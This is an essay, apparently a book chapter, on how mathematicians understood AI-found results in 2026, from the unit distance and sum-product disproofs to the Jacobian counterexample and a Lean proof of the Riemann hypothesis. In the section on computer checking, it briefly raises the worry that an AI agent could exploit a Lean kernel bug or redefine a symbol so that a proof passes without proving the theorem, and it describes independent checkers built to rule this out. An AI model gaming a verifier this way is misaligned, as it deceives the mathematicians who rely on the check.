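The model's proof used many primes. Each additional prime gave more steps, but it also added a condition on the number systems and made it harder to keep the losses down. After reading the proof, Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, saw that a single prime is enough if one uses high powers of its factors. With powers up to k, each pair of factors offers k + 1 choices instead of 2. The simplified proof uses the prime 101 and takes a few pages when written for a reader who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. Alon and colleagues call the model's version "unnecessarily subtle".

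They also traced the ideas to earlier papers. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, complains that the model's paper doesn't properly cite closely related work. Proper citation matters for teaching as well as for credit, because a reader who wants to learn a technique needs to know where else people have used it.

The model's own proof gave no explicit value for the exponent. The simplified proof gives 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed amount above 1 refutes the conjecture, so Alon and colleagues chose their numbers for simplicity. The gain is so small that n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for the extra factor to reach 2. Sawin separately raised the exponent to about 1.014, for which a 22-digit n is enough.

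Sawin also worked out where the idea is likely to stop working. One can try growing number systems on two related problems, finding how few different distances n points can have and the unit distance problem in three dimensions. In the planar unit distance problem, a useful prime at least doubles the number of choices. In these two problems, a prime p contributes a factor of only about 1 + 1/p, which for 101 is about 1.01, far too little to make up for the losses. Someone who can predict this from the structure of the argument understands it in roughly de Regt and Dieks's sense.

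Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the checking went smoothly partly because the argument was short. He suspects people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer one. Readability is also a concern for the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians obtained with AI in November 2026.

### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website devoted to Erdős's problems, explains the failure to find the construction earlier by listing what would have had to coincide. A good mathematician would have had to:

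1. spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture;
2. try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
3. think it worthwhile to generalise the grid to other number systems;
4. know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory that supplies the sequences of systems, to see that existing results would finish the job.

The third condition was harder to meet than it sounds. Sawin points out that the natural way to generalise the grid is to choose another number system, keep it fixed and let the set of points grow. This gives exactly Erdős's bound for every system. A mathematician who tried a few systems would see no improvement and no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using varying number systems, but had kept their size bounded. He thought of letting their size increase, but found it "a very scary dynamic"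 that often doesn't work out.

Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one, but she adds that no one had a particular reason to do so. Her claim is plausible, though impossible to test now.

Bloom then asks whether anyone learned anything new about the problem from the proof, and answers with "a moderated yes". It showed that constructions from number theory, including quite deep number theory, have much more to offer discrete geometry than people had suspected. If the conjecture had been true, proving it would probably have required new geometric tools or structural results. The counterexample didn't provide these, so a geometer might understandably be disappointed.

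### The sum-product conjecture

Better evidence that people had learned something soon followed. Adding the members of the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} in pairs, allowing a number to pair with itself, gives 9 different sums, and multiplying them in pairs gives 14 different products. The set {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} has 15 different sums and 9 different products. Evenly spaced numbers have few sums and geometric progressions have few products, but it seems hard for one set to have few of both.

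The sum-product conjecture, which Erdős first published in 1976, makes this precise. Write A + A for the set of sums, AA for the set of products and |A| for the size of A. The conjecture is

max(|A + A|, |AA|) ≥ |A|^(2 − o(1))

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as A gets larger. In other words, at least one of the two sets has to be nearly as large as possible.

Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, found sets that violate the conjecture by a fixed power. They started from an older example that multiplies a short geometric progression by a block of consecutive numbers. This slightly reduces the number of distinct sums and products, but not enough to disprove the conjecture, because a geometric progression spreads out quickly. They then built the same example inside number systems of growing size.

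In place of the geometric progression they use a set G of *units*, numbers whose reciprocals also belong to the system. For instance, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal is √2 − 1. Large systems have a great many units of moderate size, and multiplying two of them gives another unit not much bigger. In place of the block of consecutive numbers they use a set P that behaves like a box in d dimensions, where d is the size of the system. The set A consists of every product of a member of G and a member of P. They arrange for these products all to be different, so |A| = |G||P|. Then, for some constant C,

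|AA| ≤ |GG| · |PP| ≤ C^d · |G| · |P|² = C^d · |A|² / |G|

If G has at least (2C)^d members, the number of products is at most |A|²/2^d. As in the unit distance proof, the gain and the size of the set both grow exponentially with d, so the number of products is smaller than |A|² by a fixed power of |A|. There are also few sums, because the units are small enough that all the sums stay inside a slightly larger box.

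A rough calculation gives an improvement in the exponent of at least 0.00000087. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's result inspired them to revisit using large number systems. Early on, they used the language model GPT-5.5 Pro to discuss ideas, and it suggested one lemma, a short argument that replaced a more complicated theorem. They describe the rest, including all the main ideas, as human. Their work wasn't quite unaided, but it comes close to meeting Ross King's test, because people took an idea from a machine and used it to solve a different problem that they had been unable to solve. The new proof also needed much less number theory than the unit distance proof, so Bloom and colleagues must have identified which part of the idea they needed.

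Other mathematicians took the idea further. In June Cosmin Pohoata used similar methods to refute a conjecture of György Elekes. Roche-Newton, Schildkraut and Warren (2026), in *More sum-product type counterexamples*, reused the same set A and found that even AA + A + A, which contains every number of the form ab + c + d with a, b, c and d in A, is smaller than expected by a fixed power. This disproves several other common beliefs. It also implies that xy + z takes fewer values on some sets of real numbers than it can on any comparable set of whole numbers, and apparently nobody had proved such a difference for any polynomial before. They also name problems where the method doesn't seem to work, such as the size of A(A + A). They used generative AI to develop their ideas, so their paper is weaker evidence of what people can do alone.

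### The autonomous disproofs

Language models could also disprove the sum-product conjecture without help from Bloom and colleagues. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) ran a simple agent eight times and got a correct disproof in seven runs. In the eighth, the agent failed but correctly identified the gap in its argument.

Huang told the agent that a theorem disproving the conjecture had recently been proved and that mathematicians accepted it. The instructions included the theorem's statement, which asserts that the counterexamples exist. Huang then asked only for a plan, a full proof and a critical review, gave no hint about number systems, and turned off web search. The version of GPT-5.5 Pro dated from April, before either disproof was public, so it couldn't have learned the trick from them. All seven proofs still use number systems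 of growing size.

There were two other machine disproofs. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that an agent based on the company's Claude Mythos model had produced one autonomously, but nobody has reported how often the agent succeeds or what it costs. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI published the other, which Boris Alexeev had obtained from GPT-5.5 Pro. Huang rightly excludes this one from the autonomous cases, because the prompt included the unit distance proof and an instruction to use the same approach.

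These runs undermine the claim that people were needed to extend the machine's idea. A public model could have disproved the conjecture before they did, given only the right statement to prove. Knowing that the conjecture was false was a real advantage, but Huang notes that separate runs could attempt a proof and a disproof for about twice the cost. People still had to ask the question, and apparently nobody had put it to the model in that form.

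But the runs don't rule out that Bloom and colleagues learned something, since a student who solves a problem learns from it even if the teacher could have solved it too. Mathematicians may also learn something from two of Huang's proofs, which take every suitable number in a carefully shaped region instead of using units. This approach requires less background in number theory, although counting the numbers in the region is more technical.

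### Gowers's measure of difficulty

How much did the unit distance proof teach, then? Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine, proposes a measure of a proof's difficulty that helps with this question. Take the shortest set of hints that would let an expert rebuild the proof, and write it as a string of k zeros and ones. An expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible strings, so the difficulty is roughly

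2^k + t

where t is the time the expert needs to rebuild the proof once the hints are known. With 10 bits of hints there are about a thousand strings to try, and an expert might manage alone. With 40 bits there are about a trillion.

For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. He thinks this should count as more than the one bit needed to choose between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample, because experts were so sure the conjecture was true. If an expert had given a counterexample a 5 per cent chance of existing, for instance, learning that it exists would be worth log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. The second hint is generic and leads the expert to generalise Erdős's grid. The third, which Sawin suggested to him, is to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin thought this hint would have helped a great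 deal, but probably wouldn't have reduced the rest of the problem to an exercise.

Gowers guesses that the full set of hints is fairly short, because much of the proof was already in the literature. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about distinct distances, which brought several surprising ideas into the subject, would need many more. He admits he is "speculating wildly", and nobody has computed k for any real proof.

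If he is right, the machine's proof contained only a few things that experts didn't know. This probably understates what they learned, because the measure covers only what an expert needs to rebuild one proof, not how useful the hints are elsewhere. The third hint is one sentence long, but it helped refute the sum-product conjecture and then several related ones. The measure also depends on who the expert is. A geometer who has never studied class field theory would need far more than three hints and would learn far more from the proof.

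Huang's experiment gives a rough comparison between people and machines. Bloom and colleagues had seen the first and third hints applied before they disproved the sum-product conjecture. GPT-5.5 Pro had only the equivalent of the first, and it found the third itself in most runs. Bloom attributes such successes to AI systems' superhuman patience, which he says keeps them pursuing approaches that people dismiss. If he is right, these results can be useful to people mainly as evidence about which discouraging approaches are worth trying again.

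### The Jacobian counterexample

The unit distance proof included its reasoning, but Alpöge posted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture as a bare formula on social media on 19 July 2026. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had found it using Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.

The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, which send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volume near a point. If the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't fold or flatten space, so it sends any two points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map reverses it. The map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) is a simple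 example. Its determinant is 1, and subtracting x² from the second coordinate undoes it.

Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points have the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4) nearly every term is zero, and the image is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

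F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Reversing the signs of x and y leaves F₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of F₂ and F₃, so the point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also has the same image. The conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in all higher dimensions.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with the proof assistant Isabelle, and others did so with Lean on the same day. These checks did not explain why the map works. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, estimated how unlikely such a map looks. Its determinant could have 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant one must be zero, which makes 1,329 conditions (some copies of the post mistakenly give 1,299). The map's three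 polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total.

### From a coincidence to an explanation

Tao calls the work of explaining such a result "digestion". His explanation starts with the map that multiplies a linear polynomial at + b by a quadratic polynomial ct² + dt + e to give a cubic. If a cubic has three different roots, any of them can go with the linear factor, so three different pairs map to the same cubic.

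If the product changes very slightly, its roots move only slightly, so one can still tell which of them belongs to the linear factor, as long as that root was separate from the other two. Someone who knows the original factors can therefore recover the factors of the new product, although the product alone doesn't determine them. The map is thus reversible close to each point but not as a whole, as a counterexample requires.

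The pair of polynomials has five coefficients, and Tao uses two equations to reduce the five dimensions to three:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

ad + bc = 1

The left side of the first equation is zero exactly when the two factors share a root, so setting it to 1 ensures that they don't. It also rules out doubling one factor and halving the other. The second equation fixes the t² coefficient of the product, leaving three coefficients that can vary. Up to trivial changes of variable, these three coefficients are Alpöge's map.

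Translating the three points back into polynomials shows why they collide:

| Point | First factor | Second factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | t² − 1/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | t − 1/2 | t + 1/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −t − 1/2 | −t + 1/2 |

The product is t² − 1/4 each time. (It counts as a cubic whose third root is at infinity, so the first factor can be the constant 1.) Someone who sees this can believe that three points share an image without checking the arithmetic.

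The pairs that satisfy the two equations form a curved three-dimensional shape inside a five-dimensional space, but the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, so Tao still had to show that polynomial changes of variable turn one into the other. When a is not zero, one can solve the equations for d and e and choose b and c freely. When a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. Each value of a therefore gives a flat plane, and a calculation shows that the planes fit together smoothly. This works only for one kind of second equation, and it fails, for example, if the equation fixes the t³ coefficient instead of the t² coefficient. Tao wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

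A month later, in August, van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) supplied one without using AI, in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*. He proved a general test for when shapes of this kind are equivalent to ordinary space. Here the test depends on perfect cubes such as (αt + β)³, whose t² coefficient is 3α²β. Because of the factor α², the surface of cubics with no t² term touches the curve of perfect cubes at one point without following it too closely, which is exactly the condition needed. The t³ coefficient is α³, so the surface of cubics with no t³ term follows the curve too closely. The theorem covers the step that Tao could only establish by calculation.

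AI also helped explain the counterexample. According to van Dobben de Bruyn, Andy Jiang used AI to find the first geometric explanation, which appeared a day after the counterexample. Tao built on an explanation already posted online and also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations. Readers can learn from the explanation because they can now follow it and use it without these tools.

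Mathematicians have already varied the construction. Gallagher found an infinite family of counterexamples within a day, and Speyer soon gave another geometric account, using the tangent lines of a curve. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) generalised Speyer's account to higher dimensions. Its methods give maps in every dimension above two for which the number of points that typically share an image can be as large as one likes.

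### Finding the map by hand

Arno van den Essen (2026) asked, in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, whether a person could have found the counterexample with algebra like that taught in school. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and learned of the counterexample from a former student.

His method starts with something another former student, Stefan Maubach, noticed. The third polynomial in Alpöge's map factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), and no polynomial in a reversible map can factor like this. So one way to look for a counterexample is to choose a polynomial that factors and try to find two partners that make the determinant constant. Van den Essen chose x + x²y + x³z, assumed that the partners contained z only to the first power, and made the simplest choice whenever the equations allowed several. A few pages of calculation fix all the unknown numbers,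 and the result is Alpöge's map apart from a rescaling of the coordinates.

In Gowers's terms, this suggests another short set of hints: look for a counterexample, make one polynomial factor, and keep the other two simple in z. But Van den Essen already knew the answer, which made it easier for him to tell which choices were "most likely". He had worked on the problem for four decades, and he admits that he at first thought it was too much to hope that the even simpler polynomial x + x²y could belong to a counterexample. By changing variables in the machine's finished map, he found that it can.

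He also explains why the same shortcut fails in two dimensions. An older theorem of Magnus implies that a two-dimensional counterexample can't contain a polynomial whose degree is prime, and x + x²y has degree 3. As of November 2026, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) still lists the two-dimensional case as open.

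## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the effort to make it readable

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much longer and harder to explain than the Jacobian counterexample, which was three lines long and which mathematicians began explaining within a day. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 files of Lean code and a four-page note. The code runs to about 17 million lines, which is probably more than all the Lean that people have written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent checkers accepted the proof within a day. By early December mathematicians could explain why a certain estimate about primes implies the hypothesis, but they were still struggling to explain why the estimate holds.

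The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … Leonhard Euler found that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, so the function carries information about the primes. The sum has a finite value only when s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one natural way to extend the function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part ½. This is equivalent to saying that the primes occur so regularly that the number of them up to x differs from a standard estimate by not much more than √x. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is too high by about 130, well below √x = 1,000.

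### What the computer check guarantees

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, had posted four questions to ask about any proof that exists only as code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches them to the checks that followed. The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, gave their answers in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

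1. *Is the formal statement the right one?* Yes. It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. People wrote it before the proof existed, as part of the project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so nobody could have tailored it to fit.
2. *Does the code compile?* Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Yes. Two separate programs compared the theorem at the end of the code with Mathlib's statement. This rules out a trick in which the code redefines a symbol to make the theorem trivial.
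4. *Is the proof valid?* Yes. Several programs by different people, in different programming languages, checked every step.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who had worked on murmurations with Will Sawin, was the first to compile the whole proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it relies on only three axioms, the standard ones that nearly all of Mathlib uses. One independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes to go through the proof on a large computer, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

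Mathematicians had some reason to want more than one checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI systems became very good at finding software bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of whether a proof is valid. Some wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has never seen an agent try this without being asked to, but he wrote con-leche partly in response to that concern. It has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. An error in the Riemann proof would have had to get past con-leche and all the other checkers.

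No program can confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Fortunately, the statement is short. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only support it. For the zeta function, the claim is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then s has real part ½.

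The release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that treat primes differently according to their remainders on division by a fixed number. The wording needs more care here, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows by removing one clause at a time. Deleting the factor for the prime 2 from Euler's product gives (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), which is one of these L-functions. It is zero wherever 2ˢ = 1, for instance at s ≈ 9.06i, which has real part 0. The formal statement excludes such zeros because it covers only those with real part strictly between 0 and 1. If it said "at least 0", it would be false. A reader has to know about these zeros to see that the strict inequality is necessary and not a loophole.

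A reader can learn what Alpöge and Claude proved from about twenty lines, but the checkers don't help explain why it is true. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, made this complaint on the day of the release. He says in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the purpose of mathematics is to ask "why?", and that the code doesn't answer that at all.

### One hard estimate and two familiar steps

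Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician who has been mapping the code, divides the argument into three parts in the atlas *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026). The first and hardest part uses arithmetic to establish an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The second uses analysis to turn the bound into a region where the zeta function has no zeros. The third uses a symmetry of the function to show that the remaining zeros lie on the critical line.

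The simplest of the sums is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y, summed over n up to y

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a prime p or a power of p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. The terms after the sum cancel its expected size, leaving a constant, log 2π ≈ 1.838. Anything beyond that constant measures how irregular the primes are. At y = 10, for example, the sum is 9.114 and its expected size is 9.092, a difference of about 0.022.

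Each zero of the zeta function adds to G a wave whose height grows like yᵝ, where β is the real part of the zero, so a zero with real part ½ adds a wave that grows like √y. If the hypothesis is true, the sum of all the waves stays between about −0.046√y and 0.046√y, or within ±0.146 at y = 10. A single zero with β = 0.6 would eventually break this limit by any factor, because y^0.6 is ten times √y when y is 10¹⁰ and a hundred times √y when y is 10²⁰.

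The hard estimate gives an upper bound on sums of this kind, but no matching lower bound. For any small number ε, the proof constructs a family of functions related to zeta and combines their sums, using only positive weights. The combined sum stays below x^(½ + 9ε) at every x in a window from Y to Y^(3/2). If Y is a million, for example, the window ends at a billion. Such windows exist for arbitrarily large Y.

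To see why a ceiling is enough, suppose there were a zero with β = 0.6. With ε = 0.005, the ceiling grows like x^0.545, while the wave from that zero grows like x^0.6. For large enough x, the wave should rise through the ceiling unless waves from other zeros cancel it. The proof rules out cancellation with the Mellin transform, a standard tool that separates the waves by turning each zero into a point where the transformed function becomes infinite. Differentiating the transform many times concentrates nearly all the weight on one range of x, which can be chosen to lie inside a window. Contributions from the same zero in different functions add up because the weights in the combination are positive.

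The missing floor doesn't matter, because of an argument number theorists have used since Edmund Landau's work more than a century ago. The distance from the sum up to its ceiling is never negative inside a window, and a quantity that is never negative can't contain a wave much taller than its average. A zero with β = 0.6 would produce such a wave. The same argument works for any β above ½ if ε is small enough, so there are no zeros to the right of ½.

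The last step of the proof uses symmetry. Riemann showed that a simple formula relates ζ(s) and ζ(1 − s), so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. No zero has real part 0.6, so none has real part 0.4 either.

People can already explain the analysis and the symmetry. Naskręcki's project has also checked them separately in Lean, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption. A reader can therefore trust that the ceiling implies the hypothesis without reading the millions of lines that prove the ceiling.

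### Where the ceiling comes from

According to Alpöge, the hard estimate derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used around 1970 to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. To show that such a curve can't have too many points, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point of the curve, in the way that (t − 3)⁵ is zero five times at t = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at each point, there are at most 100 points. More repetition gives a better bound, but again only an upper bound.

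A zero of a function is repeated when at least the first derivative is also zero there. For example, (t − 3)⁵ and its first four derivatives are all zero at t = 3. Nobody knows a useful way to differentiate a whole number, so for decades there was no obvious way to extend Stepanov's trick to ordinary primes. The new proof imitates repeated zeros with theta lifts. An automorphic form is a function with a great deal of symmetry, and a theta lift is a known way to turn one such form into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift acts somewhat like repeating a zero once more. Claude suggested chaining about √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, which means about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge picked this suggestion as the one that would most astonish other mathematicians.

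This gives an outsider some idea of the strategy, but it doesn't explain why the chain works. The proof also needs Galois representations, which translate automorphic forms into symmetries of equations, and bounds of the kind used in Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory. Naskręcki's atlas links these parts to the lines of code that contain them, but his project has individually checked only some of them.

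The proof is also hard to follow because it uses so many kinds of mathematics. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Zador, a neuroscientist, tried to measure this range in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with steps in effect spread over 12 fields, and 29 per cent of its links between steps joined two different fields. These figures are rough. Zador warns that software produced them from file names and the names of results. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* sorts the files with a different automatic classifier, whose label for a file matches a language model's reading of it only about half the time. A proof this long might also use more fields than it needs.

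### Making the proof shorter

Much of the original code was unnecessary, as Alpöge expected. Many news stories repeated Alpöge's claim that an English version ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted three days after the release that this was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he bet that most of them were unnecessary too.

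Volunteers first tried trimming the code directly. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counts 17.5 million lines on 20 November and 13.7 million six days later, a reduction of about a fifth. Meanwhile, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof from top to bottom. They released a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact edition of about 76,000. (Dehaye counts 478,000 lines for the readable edition in the volunteers' shared copy, and the difference may just come from formatting or from what each person counted.)

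The compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran it through six checkers, and all accepted it. So almost all of the original 17 million lines had nothing to do with why the hypothesis is true. This should encourage anyone who hopes to understand the proof, but at 50 lines to a page the compact edition would still fill 6,000 pages.

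The two editions also show that a shorter proof isn't always easier to read. The compact edition is a quarter as long as the readable one, because Lean can verify a terse step as easily as one written out in full. Line counts are a good way to find waste, but beyond some point cutting lines removes things a human reader needs.

Progress seems to have slowed after the rewrite. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, found that volunteers made more than 2,000 changes in the next two days, yet the number of definitions and results that the final theorem depends on fell by only 1.5 per cent. He thinks the effort is stuck and that only a new mathematical idea, not more tidying, will restart it. Two days is a short time to judge from, and Dehaye had been working on his own shorter version when Anthropic overtook him. But one of his examples supports his view. The rewritten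 proof uses a positive number without working out its value. Lean can check the proof as long as the number is shown to exist, but a number theorist will want to know the value, because an unexplained constant often turns out to be a familiar quantity, and recognising it can reveal what the step is about.

### Explaining it in English

The expositions appeared even sooner than the shorter code. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version a day later. He wrote the guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, models from three companies. It covers only the zeta function and is meant to read like a classical number theory paper.

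Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, (M), which bounds a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces (M) to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so (M) itself remains unproved in the guide. It lists what it takes from the Lean code, and it works through the simplest case in full, using the lemniscate, a figure-eight curve. The guide and Naskręcki's atlas stop at about the same place, which is probably where the difficulty lies.

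*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists several later efforts. Rubinstein followed the guide with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that states precisely which steps it accepts without proof. Axiom, which builds AI systems for mathematics, extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for families of number fields, number systems like those in the unit distance proof.

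| Version | Made by | Length | What it takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Lean proof | Alpöge and Claude | about 17 million lines | Lean's three axioms |
| Readable Lean edition | Sernau and colleagues, with Claude | about 300,000 lines | The same axioms |
| Compact Lean edition | Sernau and colleagues, with Claude | about 76,000 lines | The same axioms |
| Guide for the zeta function | Rubinstein, with three models | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind (M) |
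| Readable account | Adriazola, with Claude | 73 pages | Several steps, which it lists |
| Extension to number fields | Axiom | – | Three published theorems |

No text yet offers a proof that is both complete and readable. In the table, the versions that prove every step are thousands of pages long, and those that a person could read in a week leave out some or all of the hard part.

Axiom's extension is harder to judge. It used the method to solve a new problem within ten days, which is good evidence that the method is general and doesn't depend on some accident of the zeta function. Although this might seem to meet Ross King's test, it isn't good evidence that people understand the method, because an AI system can adapt a Lean proof without anyone grasping why it works. In the sum-product case, by contrast, mathematicians came up with all the main ideas themselves.

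### What number theorists understand so far

McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying on 24 November, a day before the rewrite, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Taken literally, that is now a little too strong, since people can explain how the ceiling forces the zeros onto the line. But that explanation assumes the ceiling, which contains nearly all the difficulty.

Alpöge cannot yet explain the proof either. He found the analogy with Stepanov's argument and guided the early work, but he has said that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. For the parts where Claude was the expert, his four-page note paraphrases a summary written by a model, and he apologised in advance in case it made no sense. Radziwiłł did find "nonsensical statements" in the note. Alpöge says he intends to study the proof himself,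 and he may not be able to clear up those statements until he has.

Experts have begun teaching the proof. On 1 December Jack Thorne, a Cambridge number theorist, lectured on it to hundreds of mathematicians, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Thorne is an expert on the links between automorphic forms and Galois representations, so he is better placed than most to follow the hard part. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose views Torres summarises, expects that distilling the ideas will take years. That may be too pessimistic given how much happened in the first ten days, although nearly all the quick progress so far has been in shortening and organising the proof rather than explaining the estimate.

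The Riemann proof is partway through the second of the four steps from machine to person. People can learn the analysis, but most of the arithmetic is still in a form that only a computer can check.

### When models write the explanations

A model was involved in nearly every text that now explains the proof. Without models there would be much less to read, since two days is far too little time for a person to write 265 pages about unfamiliar mathematics. But people usually learn a subject by writing an exposition of it, so someone who directs a model to write one may not be able to answer questions about it afterwards.

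Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, calls the record of AI exposition "decidedly mixed", because models tend to explain trivial points at length and the interesting parts too briefly. In an extreme example from Alpöge, the first theorem of the enormous write-up he decided not to release began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

Models do much better with familiar material. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an illustrated introduction to the hypothesis that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at the request of Casey Dunn of Yale. It explains Euler's product by noting that the factor for 2 accounts for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the factor for 3 accounts for 1, 3, 9 and so on, and multiplying the two gives every number built from 2s and 3s exactly once. The explanation is good, and a reader can check it by hand. But the model could learn from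 more than two centuries of people explaining Euler's product, while nobody has ever explained a chain of √X theta lifts.

Readers who can't tell whether a passage is right may judge it by how well it reads, which can give them an illusion of understanding. A proof written without AI shows how unreliable that judgment can be. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Brian Conrad, an expert in the field, had studied it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

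The same method works on explanations. One can translate each claim in an exposition into Lean and check whether it follows from the claims before it, as Naskręcki's project did for the analysis. This also exposes what an author has assumed. Rubinstein states such assumptions openly, as thirteen hypotheses, but a more fluent text could have replaced them with "a standard argument shows" and left readers thinking they had seen a proof.

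The statements in an explanation can all be true and in the right order and still leave a reader no wiser, so Lean can't be used to judge whether a correct explanation is a good one. A better test is whether the reader can answer questions that the explanation doesn't address, such as why the chain needs about √X lifts and what would go wrong with half as many. Number theorists also traditionally ask anyone who claims to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true where the argument fails for a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied in 1936. That function has the same kind of symmetry as zeta, but it has no product over primes, and some of its zeros are off the line. An explanation of the ceiling that works equally well for both functions is therefore wrong, however clearly it reads. A real explanation must use the product in an essential way, and a reader who has understood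 it should be able to point to the step that fails for Davenport and Heilbronn's function.

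## Whether a proof that nobody has read adds to human knowledge

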